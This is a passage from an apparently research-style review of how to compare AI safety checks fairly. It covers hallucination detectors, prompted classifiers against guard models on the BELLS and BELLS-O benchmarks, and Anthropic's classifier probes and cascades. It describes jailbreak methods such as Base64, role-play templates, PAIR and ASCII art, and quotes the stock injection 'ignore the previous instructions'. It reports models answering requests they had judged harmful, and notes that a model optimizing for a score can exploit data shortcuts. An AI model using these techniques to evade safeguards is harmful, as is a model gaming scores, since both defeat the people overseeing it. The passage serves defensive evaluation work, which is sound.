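| Length variation | Standard deviation of ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy beat all three length measures on both models. Mean length beat every other elaborate method on Mistral, but only effective rank on Llama, where length variation also narrowly beat Eigenscore. The comparison somewhat overstates how useful length is, because a deployer would have to pick one measure in advance, and the best of the three on Llama was the worst on Mistral. Two of them also need ten answers to each question, so they take a fair amount of compute.

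Length had a bigger effect on the older labelling method. Many earlier studies used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and treated answers with little overlap as hallucinations. But a long, correct answer to a short question contains many words that the reference lacks. Janiak and colleagues found that Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens (word pieces) consistently fell below the usual cut-off, whether or not they were true. A detector that responds to length will score well against such labels. With Mistral on one dataset, perplexity scored 0.852 against the ROUGE labels and 0.584 against GPT-4o-mini's. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, which suggests that it is partly an indirect measure of length.

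Even with better labels, wrong answers were longer on average than correct ones. Length could therefore be a useful signal for a deployer whose model gives short factual answers. It would probably fail for a model that writes essays, because a long essay may just be thorough.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a cruder shortcut. In some popular tests, including HaluEval, the input contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer. Their simple baseline compares the wording of the two answers and uses no information from inside the model. Nobody could deploy it, because a real user's question doesn't come with the correct answer, but it scored 0.98 on HaluEval. Their own probe scored 0.96 there, and only 0.62 when they reran it on answers the model had generated freely.

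On HaluBench, where the input doesn't include the answer, that probe and an older one from 2023 both reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged about 0.88 across 12 models. The paper gives inconsistent scores for the text baseline on this dataset, about 0.50 in one figure and 0.77 in the main results table. If the table is right, wording explains much of the probes' score, but they still score 0.14 higher than the baseline. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, both probes scored slightly below 0.5, no better than guessing.

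Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models, which are small enough to run on a phone or laptop, using 200 trivia questions per model. The simple baseline measured how many words the model's answer shared with five further answers to the same question. It scored 0.836 on Llama 3.2, ahead of semantic entropy at 0.691, and 0.873 on Qwen2.5, slightly behind semantic entropy at 0.892. The confidence intervals overlapped on both models, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the baseline is statistically indistinguishable from the two more complex detectors that also compare several answers.

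These results are weak evidence that the methods are equally good. Llama got 12 of the 200 questions right and Qwen got 5, so each score depends on how the detector ranked a handful of correct answers. The interval for semantic entropy on Llama runs from 0.499 to 0.859, so the detector could be useless or very good. The ranking of the four detectors nearly reversed between the two models, but two random rankings of four items would differ at least that much about one time in six. The baseline also needs the same five extra answers as its rivals, so it only saves the step of comparing their meanings. A rule that called every answer a hallucination would have been right 94% of the time on Llama and 97.5% on Qwen. If a deployer's model is as inaccurate as Qwen was here, improving the model matters more than adding a detector.

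### A simple rule for raising the alarm

A detector has a score and a rule for when that score triggers an alarm, and researchers can simplify one without the other. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) keeps an elaborate score but simplifies the rule. A separate verifier model rates the output for safety after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the rating falls below a fixed threshold.

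The threshold comes from labelled examples. The deployer picks the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then the strictest threshold that satisfies

(safe examples flagged + 1) / (safe examples + 1) ≤ accepted rate

With 199 safe examples and an accepted false positive rate of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 9 of them, since (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 5%. The false positive rate in use then stays within the limit on average over possible sets of examples, provided the deployer's traffic resembles the examples. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a more cautious version that keeps the rate within the limit with high probability instead of on average.

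The rival method trains a separate statistical model for each step and combines the evidence in a sequential test. Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematical solutions, attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers, and a set of harmful single exchanges. The simple threshold was competitive. It had the highest detection rate on the single exchanges, though a version of the sequential test did better on the provocations. The threshold raised its correct alarms earlier on all three, after about half of the solution in the mathematical task. An early alarm lets the deployer stop an answer before the user has read most of it.

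Simplifying the score reduced detection much more. On Mistral's mathematical solutions, the researchers replaced the verifier with the probabilities that Mistral had assigned to its own words, which were available at no extra cost. At a false positive rate of about 30%, the detection rate fell from over 90% to around 50%. For this task, a deployer could save money by using a simpler alarm rule, but dropping the verifier would miss many more errors.

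### Baselines written by a language model

Building a good simple baseline takes time, and researchers have little incentive to build one that might match their own method. Ellington and colleagues (October 2026) suggest having a language model build it. For each of the 36 scientific tasks described earlier, they gave the model one attempt to write a single script and run it for up to 30 minutes. They repeated this five times per task.

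They measure the result with a quantity called simple baseline strength:

strength = (baseline's score − trivial predictor's score) / (published method's score − trivial predictor's score)

A baseline's strength has the same form as the skill score, with the published method in place of a perfect one, so a strength of 1 means that the baseline matches the published method. In one task, finding where cells attach phosphate groups to proteins, the trivial predictor scores 0.50 and the published method 0.95. A baseline that scored 0.93 (an invented figure) would have a strength of 0.43/0.45, or about 96%.

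That is close to the study's median of 95.5%. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because six tasks had a strength below 50%. In all six, the model had to work from raw sequences, structures or atomic coordinates instead of a ready-made table of features, although it did well on several other tasks of that kind.

The choice of trivial predictor can considerably change a baseline's strength, which is the share of the published method's improvement over the trivial predictor that the baseline achieves. In a task on how chemicals affect gene expression, the trivial predictor reaches a correlation of 0.862 with the true values, and the published method reaches 0.973. A baseline with a correlation of 0.95 would have a strength of about 79%. Its strength would be 98% if it were measured from a correlation of zero.

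The headline figures exclude failed runs, so the mean makes the method look more reliable than it is. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced nothing that could be scored, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged. On one task, four of the five attempts failed.

The task descriptions also gave the model the published score it had to beat for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. This didn't reveal the test answers, and an audit found no scripts that used the published score, but a person building a baseline for an unpublished method wouldn't have such a target. The original papers may also have been in the model's training data. Finally, Ellington and colleagues used the published scores instead of rerunning the methods under the same conditions.

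None of the 36 tasks concerned safety, so we can't assume that simple baselines would close 95% of the gap for guard models or probes. A team with a labelled set of harmful and harmless requests could easily test this by giving a language model the training portion and half an hour of computing time, then comparing the script it writes with the team's own check.

If the script did nearly as well, the team would still have to find out why, because a language model optimizing for a high score can exploit a shortcut in the data as readily as a probe can. Ellington and colleagues dropped a task from a smaller, separate comparison because the number of times each row appeared in the test file revealed that row's label. A short script makes such shortcuts easier to find, since the team can read it and see which features it uses.

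## Prompted general models and specialised guard models as alternatives

A deployer that wants to screen for harmful requests usually chooses between a prompted classifier and a guard model, so one of the two is often the right baseline for a new check. A prompted classifier relies on what a general model has already learned about harm and on the deployer's prompt, while a guard model applies the categories its developer trained it on.

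### Setting up and running each

A prompted classifier is the only alternative that nearly every deployer could have running within a day. It requires an account with a model provider, an instruction of a sentence or two, and a few lines of code to read the answer. Most deployers already have the account because their chatbot runs on a provider's model. They need no labelled data, and they can change the definition of harm by editing the instruction.

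A guard model takes more work to set up than a prompted general model if the deployer hosts it. The deployer has to rent a graphics processor, install serving software, put each request into the model's own template and translate its output into a yes or no. The documentation for *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, a testing tool from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes separate small functions for formatting the input, logging in and reading the result, because every system does these differently. Some companies also offer guard models as hosted services, which are about as easy to set up as a prompted general model.

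Running costs depend heavily on traffic. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) priced both kinds of check on 1,400 mostly short requests. Per 1,000 requests, GPT-5.2 cost about $0.49 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general model from OpenAI, cost about $0.06. The 8-billion-parameter version of the guard model Qwen3Guard cost $0.13 when it handled one request at a time on a rented processor, but $0.004 in batches of 512.

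The batched price assumes that the processor is always busy. A deployer that reserves one all month at the paper's rate of $1.50 an hour pays about $1,100, however many requests arrive. GPT-5.2 would cost that much at roughly 2.2 million requests a month, and gpt-oss-120b at roughly 17 million. A firm with 1,000 requests a day would pay about $15 a month for GPT-5.2. Longer requests would lower both thresholds, since providers charge by the token.

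Guard models are usually faster than prompted general models. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request, compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.04 for GPT-5.2, though the Qwen3Guard figure excludes network time.

### BELLS: a one-line prompt against commercial products

In early 2025, CeSIA tested whether products sold or published as safeguards outperform general models given a simple prompt. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five specialised systems with six general models in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. The general models all received the same instruction, which begins "You are a classifier that determines if prompts are harmful or benign" and asks for a 0 or a 1.

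The benchmark, called BELLS, contains 330 harmless requests, 330 borderline ones and 330 harmful ones. The harmful requests cover 11 categories:

- harassment and discrimination
- malware and hacking
- physical harm
- economic harm
- fraud and deception
- disinformation
- sexual content
- privacy
- expert advice
- government decision-making
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

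The researchers also turned these requests into more than 5,000 jailbreaks of three types. Syntactic attacks disguise the text, for example by reversing it or encoding it in Base64. Narrative attacks wrap the request in a story or role-play taken from a template. Generative attacks use PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request to get it past the target.

They scored each system like this:

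BELLS score = ¼ × detection rate on jailbreaks + ¼ × detection rate on direct requests + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

A perfect system scores 1. A trivial predictor scores 0.5, whether it always answers "harmless" or always answers "harmful". (The paper gives 0.66 for "always harmful", which doesn't follow from its formula.)

| System | Jailbreaks caught | Direct requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | BELLS score |
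|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 89.0% | 84.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
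| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The paper's own table swaps the headings of the two detection columns. The order here follows CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard*.

All six general models ranked above all five specialised systems, but the ranking is not a clean comparison of the two groups. NeMo, one of the specialised systems, is itself a prompted classifier that used GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. GPT-4 beat it with a shorter prompt, which shows that a better model can make up for a shorter prompt but is little evidence about specialised training. NeMo's score is also statistically indistinguishable from Mistral Large's.

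LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, at the bottom of the table, are detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections, so they unsurprisingly failed to flag direct requests for something harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues tested them on direct requests anyway because a real filter has to handle both. That is a fair test for a deployer who uses LLM Guard as its only protection, but one whose model already refuses direct requests reliably might still benefit from a jailbreak detector.

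But LLM Guard seems to have detected the jailbreak wrapper rather than the harm inside it. According to CeSIA, it flagged 80% of harmless requests in jailbreak form, about the same share as for harmful ones. NeMo's detection rate was 68 percentage points higher for harmful than for harmless requests when they were asked directly, but only 7 points higher when they were in jailbreak form. Even GPT-4's gap shrank from 83 points to 54. The BELLS score leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak form. How much they matter depends on the deployer's users. Few people put everyday requests into jailbreak templates, but novelists do write long role-plays with villains, which may resemble jailbreaks.

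GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage, since the researchers used it for the first round of labelling. Two safety experts reviewed the borderline and harmful labels.

Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, was tested only on direct requests. It caught about 63% on average, less than any of the general models. On expert advice, however, it did best of all the systems, catching 47% compared with 30% for GPT-4 and 3% for DeepSeek V3. The general models' one-line prompt doesn't specify that such requests count as harmful, so a deployer who wants to block them could probably close much of this gap by adding a sentence to the prompt.

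### Recognising harm without refusing it

Mariaccia and colleagues also asked models whether requests were harmful and then, separately, sent them the same requests. The models often answered requests they had classified as harmful. They measured this inconsistency at about 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. According to the definition under the paper's chart, these figures also include refusals of requests that the model had called benign, so the rates for answering harmful requests alone may be lower.

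A model's refusals are therefore a poor guide to what the same model could catch as a classifier. In an invented example, a chatbot's model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests but would classify 90 of them as harmful if asked. A guard model that blocks 85, including those 60, adds 25 to what the refusals achieve. But the deployer could send each request to the existing model twice, first with the one-line question of whether it is harmful and then, if the verdict is "harmless", for an answer. That would stop at least 90 requests, five more than the guard model blocks.

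Refusals still correctly describe what is running today, but the deployer has to measure them directly, because a model that classifies well may refuse badly. Both models in this example date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### BELLS-O: a closer contest

CeSIA's second benchmark also measures speed and cost, and includes many more guard models. Waibl and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, covers 28 systems from 17 providers. They report that the best specialised systems matched frontier models at spotting harmful content (about 95% against 94%), at roughly a tenth of the cost and 5 to 10 times the speed. Frontier models did better on jailbreaks, but cost 10 to 50 times as much.

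The full paper covers 33 systems and softens some of these claims. Its main test of requests uses 1,100 harmful ones in 11 categories, which differ somewhat from those in BELLS, and 300 harmless ones. Here are eight of the 24 systems that took it:

| System | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompted | 93.5% | 0.3% |
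| WildGuard | Guard model | 92.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial guard service | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompted | 89.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The difference between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b isn't statistically significant. The differences within each type of model are far larger, so a deployer who chose ShieldGemma because guard models do well would miss four out of five harmful requests. Qwen3Guard's lead also depends on counting its "controversial" label as harmful, as Waibl and colleagues did. Otherwise, its detection rate falls to 82.3%. The low false positive rates come from a test without borderline cases and would probably be higher on real traffic.

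The full paper doesn't support the claim of a tenfold cost advantage. It concludes that cost depends more on how a deployer serves the model than on the model's type. At the prices above, for example, Qwen3Guard costs twice as much as gpt-oss-120b when it handles single requests, but about a fifteenth as much in large batches. The specialised systems have a steadier advantage in speed, running about five times as fast.

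The comparison may also understate what a prompted classifier can do, because every general model received the same minimal prompt. Waibl and colleagues tried two longer prompts on four models:

| Model | Accuracy with the minimal prompt | With a longer prompt | With a longer prompt that lists the harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
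| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

No prompt was best for all four models, and the choice of prompt changed Claude's accuracy by 10 percentage points. With the minimal prompt, Claude almost never flagged a harmless request, but it was less accurate than a rule that calls everything harmful, which would have scored 78.6% on this test. A deployer considering a prompted classifier should try several prompts on validation data before deciding that a guard model is better.

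Prompted models sometimes fail to give a verdict. The smaller gpt-oss-20b produced a usable verdict for only 1,124 of the 1,400 requests, and in the earlier study the Llama models failed so often that Mariaccia and colleagues dropped them. BELLS-O leaves out most such failures when it calculates detection rates. In deployment, somebody has to decide whether to block or allow requests that get no verdict.

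Overall rates can also hide poor performance in particular categories. GPT-5.2 caught 99.8% of requests about cyberattacks but only 66.6% of those about self-harm, while Qwen3Guard caught 91% of the self-harm requests. This gap would matter a great deal to someone deploying a counselling chatbot.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

On jailbreaks, the general models caught more harm and raised fewer false alarms than most of the specialised detectors. The costs below are per 1,000 requests, handled one at a time.

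| System | Type | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests in jailbreak form flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Detector | 95.3% | 81.9% | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompted | 90.5% | 15.9% | $1.05 |
| GPT-5 nano | Prompted | 89.1% | 17.9% | $0.06 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompted | 88.2% | 14.7% | $0.14 |
| PIGuard | Detector | 72.7% | 58.5% | $0.07 |

GPT-5.2 costs about 16 times as much as PIGuard, within the abstract's range of 10 to 50. But GPT-5 nano, a small general model, caught nearly as many jailbreaks as GPT-5.2 and cost no more than PIGuard. The large price difference therefore applies to the big closed models, and a deployer can get most of the benefit without one.

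Almost no system handled ASCII art, in which the attacker draws the letters of the request out of punctuation marks. The median general model caught 10% of these attacks. Two specialised detectors caught 90% or more, but they also flagged most of the harmless requests written the same way.

Prompt injection produced the opposite result. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts, while the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2%. The general models were prompted to detect harmful texts rather than injections, and an instruction to ignore the previous instructions and write a poem isn't harmful in itself. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt about injections might narrow the gap.

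### Why the two studies point different ways

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse requires the general capabilities of large models. A year later, Mariaccia and two co-authors ranked specialised systems above general models on plain requests. The studies differ in the age of the guard models, the products chosen, the test data and the treatment of cost. The published figures allow a rough check of each difference.

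The choice of products seems to explain most of the disagreement. Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard (in a newer version) appear in both studies. On plain requests and jailbreaks, they trailed the best general models in both studies when false alarms were counted. Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and the other guard models that matched the general models in BELLS-O weren't in the first study.

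Guard models have also improved, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a strong one was already available when Mariaccia and colleagues ran their comparison. WildGuard, published in 2024 before the BELLS tests, caught 92.5% of harmful requests in BELLS-O. ShieldGemma was also available, and it would presumably have done very poorly.

The new test data probably didn't favour guard models. BELLS-O dropped expert advice and government decision-making, two categories in which general models had scored poorly. Excluding them raises GPT-4's detection rate on direct requests in BELLS from about 87% to 92%, but Llama Guard 4's only from 63% to 65%. This check is incomplete because BELLS-O also added new categories, and no general model was tested on both BELLS and BELLS-O.

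Including cost changed the recommendation but can't have changed the detection rates. Qwen3Guard would have matched gpt-oss-120b even if both had been free.

As a further explanation, Waibl and colleagues suggest that specialised training is enough when the categories of harm are stable, but that disguised requests need the broader understanding of a general model. This is plausible, but their study doesn't test it, because they ran each specialised system only on its main task. The only specialised systems they ran on the jailbreak data were five jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors, which largely react to the form of an attack. They didn't run Qwen3Guard or WildGuard on it. Running Qwen3Guard on the jailbreak data would show whether general models outperform it there too, or only outperform the five detectors.

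Neither study comes from a company that sells guard models, but independent studies can still have problems with their test data. In a first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored a suspiciously high 97%. A related Mistral model had written some of the test requests. After the researchers had another model paraphrase them, the score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

### Comparisons by developers and sponsors

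OpenAI has compared its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which apply a policy that the deployer writes, with its general models. This comparison can show what specialised training adds to a particular model. The hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) presents several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right.

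| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 76.7% |

On the policy test, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 13.8 percentage points higher than gpt-oss-120b, the general model it came from, but only 3.1 points higher than gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a public set of real requests to a chatbot, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was slightly lower than gpt-5-thinking's. A deployer who would otherwise prompt gpt-oss-120b therefore gains much more from the specialised model than one who already uses gpt-5-thinking, unless the second wants to save money.

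The policy test and its labels are OpenAI's own, and the comparison includes no guard model from another company. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its models. It also says the models are slow and expensive enough that it uses smaller classifiers to select the content its internal version checks.

BELLS-O independently tested the smaller version, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On plain requests, it caught 89.0%, while the larger general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% with a one-line prompt and cost slightly less. However, that test doesn't use custom policies, which are the main reason to choose gpt-oss-safeguard.

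Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a sponsored comparison, made in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models are among those tested. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the comparison independently, and it publishes all its prompts. The gpt-oss-safeguard models received a detailed policy with definitions, exceptions and six worked examples, while the general gpt-oss models were asked in one sentence whether a safety filter should block the content. Any difference in their results could therefore come from the training, the policy or both. Artificial Analysis calls the general models an exploratory baseline, but a fairer test would have given them the same policy.

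GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is the newest general model with a stated release date in these comparisons, so deployers can already choose from later ones. In BELLS-O, newer or larger models from the same developer mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of the harmless requests in jailbreak form, down from 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but its detection rate also fell, from 90.5% to 86.4%. Deployers who upgrade the model behind a prompted classifier should therefore retest the classifier, even if the prompt stays the same.

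## Making the comparison fair

Even with the right baseline, a comparison can be misleading if one side has better training data, more tuning or easier attacks to handle. Two studies of probes, one from Anthropic and one from Google, include enough detail to show how much these differences can change a result.

### Training data

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested cheap ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons. An earlier Anthropic system used separate models for screening. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, adds about 25% to running costs. The researchers wanted to reuse computation the guarded model already does.

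The researchers tried three probes. The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and classifies the average. The moving-average probe scores every token, smooths the scores and takes the highest smoothed value, so a short dangerous passage still stands out in a long prompt. The suffix probe adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the activations there. They also tried retraining a copy of the guarded model's last layer as a classifier, using the output of the model's earlier layers as its input.

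Most of the baselines were dedicated classifiers, separate models that the researchers trained only for this task. These came in five sizes, from XS to XL, and XL was as large as the guarded model. The researchers also turned the guarded model into a prompted classifier by adding the suffix probe's question and measuring how likely the model was to answer "harmful".

The trained methods all learned from about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Using an off-the-shelf guard model as the baseline would have mixed the effect of the method with the effect of the data. This usually makes the new method look better than it is, because a team's test cases tend to resemble its training cases. Retraining the baseline on the same data avoids this bias.

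Overlap between training and test data has a similar effect. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) show that a model trained to resist attacks looks more robust when tested on prompts from its training dataset or a similar one. They recommend fixing separate training and test sets in advance and regularly releasing new test sets. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long test prompts because they contained requests that matched those in the training data.

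The models in the Anthropic study were trained on identical task data, but their earlier training differed. Each small model had been pretrained on an amount of general text proportional to its size. A company that planned to run a small classifier on all its traffic would train it for much longer, since it would pay for the extra training once and save money on every request. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that longer training, or teaching a small model to imitate a large one, might shift the comparison back in favour of small models.

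Here are the results, with costs as a percentage of what the guarded model costs to run:

| Check | Cost | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than XS |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between S and M |
| XS classifier | 0.6% | |
| S classifier | 2% | |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between S and M |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than L |
| M classifier | 9% | |
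| L classifier | 25% | |

The suffix probe falls between S and M in both compute and performance, so it may be no better than a dedicated classifier that uses the same amount of compute. The moving-average probe performs about as well with a thirtieth of the compute. The retrained layer matches a classifier that uses six times as much compute.

Anthropic keeps its models' designs confidential, so the compute figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute are only illustrative. The moving-average probe's compute would still have to be 20 times the stated figure to equal that of S. The researchers plot the prompted classifier's results but don't discuss them. A discussion would have been useful because this baseline needs no labelled data and should use about as much compute as the suffix probe, which adds the same question.

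### Thresholds and low false positive rates

A check that flags more requests will usually catch more attacks, so comparing one check at a false positive rate of 0.1% with another at 1% favours the second. The simplest correction is to set both thresholds so that the checks have the same false positive rate on the same harmless data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from Anthropic, did this by setting two competing systems to refuse 0.1% of the requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

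Researchers usually avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which is the detection rate averaged evenly over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Nine tenths of that range is above 10%, where a public chatbot would refuse too many harmless requests to be usable.

The 2025 study uses log-space AUROC instead, which plots the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale and covers only the range from 0.1% to 10%. Divided by the width of that range, it is again an average detection rate, but the stretch from 0.1% to 1% now counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. Two invented checks show the difference:

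| False positive rate | Detection rate of check A | Detection rate of check B | Weight in ordinary area | Weight in log-space area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 70% | 20% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 70% | 20% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 1% to 10% | 70% | 70% | 9% | 50% |
| Above 10% | 90% | 99% | 90% | 0 |

A deployer that can tolerate a false positive rate of 0.5% should choose A, which would catch three and a half times as many attacks as B at that rate. The area under the ROC curve also favors A when computed in log space (0.70 against 0.45 for B), whereas the ordinary area favors B (0.96 against 0.88 for A).

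Averaging the detection rate over a range of false positive rates reduces noise, although the detection rate at a single false positive rate is easier to understand. In a test with 5,000 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on just five of them, so a few odd cases can change the result. Cunningham and colleagues consider a single point too noisy for this reason.

The range is still a choice, so deployers should check that it covers the flag rate they intend to use. Anthropic's 2026 system flags 0.05% of production traffic, which is below the range. However, the harmless test requests in the 2025 study included many borderline ones from the OR-Bench dataset, so a threshold that flagged 0.1% of them would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

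### Running cost and cascades

If a new check costs ten times as much as its baseline, its better score might only reflect the larger budget. A fair comparison either gives both sides the same budget or reports the cost next to the score, as in the table above. Cost estimates should assume the traffic the deployer expects, because in BELLS-O the price of the same guard model varied about thirtyfold with batch size.

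A cascade makes it possible to spend an intermediate amount. In the 2025 study, a cheap first stage clears the requests that score below a threshold and passes the rest to the full-size classifier. The cost per request is:

cost of cascade = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. The formula leaves out harmful requests because they are a negligible part of real traffic.

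Suppose the second stage costs 100 units. With the study's illustrative costs, the options look like this:

| First stage | Its own cost | Total cost if f = 5% | Largest f within a budget of 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.9% |
| S classifier | 2 | 7 | 3% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | 9.25 | 0.75% |
| L classifier | 25 | 30 | Over budget |

The last column helps explain the study's results. As a first stage, the retrained layer generally detected more than the probe, but the probe did better when total compute was below about 5% of the full classifier's. At that budget, the retrained layer uses most of the compute itself, so it can pass on fewer than one in a hundred harmless requests to the full classifier. Either first stage could reduce compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection.

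On a fixed set of test cases, some cascades did slightly better than the full classifier alone, because the two stages make partly different mistakes. But in this design an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second, so an attacker only has to evade the weaker check. The deployer also has to measure f on its own traffic, because a test full of borderline requests will make the cascade appear to need more compute than it would in use.

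The 2026 study describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built. The first stage costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, so making the second stage cheaper would save little.

The savings that Cunningham and colleagues report in 2026 depend a great deal on the baseline. They first built a single large classifier that reads each answer together with the request, then replaced it with the cascade, and finally added probes. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier. But it also used newer models and more efficient software, and the updated second stage would have cost three times less even without a cascade. Screening in two stages therefore contributed a factor of about 1.8. (The formula gives 2.3,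 but its inputs are rounded.)

The final system, with probes, uses over 40 times less compute than the single classifier, which is the figure given in the abstract. The single classifier used about 50% more compute than Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, so a deployer still using that generation would reduce compute by a factor of about 27, and one that already had the cascade would reduce it by a factor of 8.

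### Latency

Researchers can make a check look fast by timing it on an idle machine or leaving out network delay. Averages can also hide long waits. Suppose a cascade's first stage adds no delay, its second stage adds half a second, and 5% of requests go through both. The average delay is 25 milliseconds, too short to notice, but one request in twenty takes half a second longer. In a fair test, researchers time both checks under the same load, from the user's request to the first word of the answer, and report the delay for the slowest few per cent of requests as well as the average.

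The delay a check adds also depends on whether it reads prompts or answers. For checks on prompts, Cunningham and colleagues expect only the suffix probe and the retrained layer to add a delay, since both make the guarded model process extra text. A small dedicated classifier can run alongside the guarded model and finish before the first word appears. For checks on answers, the probes and the retrained layer have the advantage because they can produce their verdicts while the model writes, whereas a separate classifier always lags at least one step behind.

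### Tuning effort

A team usually spends far more time on its own method than on the baseline, so the comparison partly measures the difference in effort. The 2025 study describes tuning the learning rate for partial retraining, the smoothing of the moving-average probe and a setting that keeps probes from fitting noise. It doesn't describe a similar search for the small dedicated classifiers, so those might perform better with more tuning.

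In an appendix to Google's study, Kramár and colleagues test their probes on 12 public classification tasks. Their linear probe reaches a median AUROC of only 0.81, while another group had reached 0.94 with logistic regression, which is also a linear method. The Google team attributes the gap to training software whose settings it had tuned for designs with at least 10 or 100 times as many parameters, and it uses the other group's stronger results as the baseline for these tasks.

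No outside result was available for the main test on cyberattacks. If the same software lowered the linear probe's performance on that test, the selected probe's skill score of +0.57 relative to the linear probe is too high.

Kramár and colleagues also trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points (called seeds) and kept the run with the lowest error on validation data. Picking the best of many runs can make a design look better than it is. If 100 equally good runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best will look about 2.5 points better than the average. Reporting the chosen run's error on separate test data, as they did, largely prevents this. For the selected probe, the benefit was small, with an error of about 2.6% instead of 2.7% for the median run.

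Choosing probes by their test error would have changed the study's conclusion. At least three probe designs had a run among the 100 with a test error between 1.7% and 1.9%, lower than the 2.04% of the study's best language model, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

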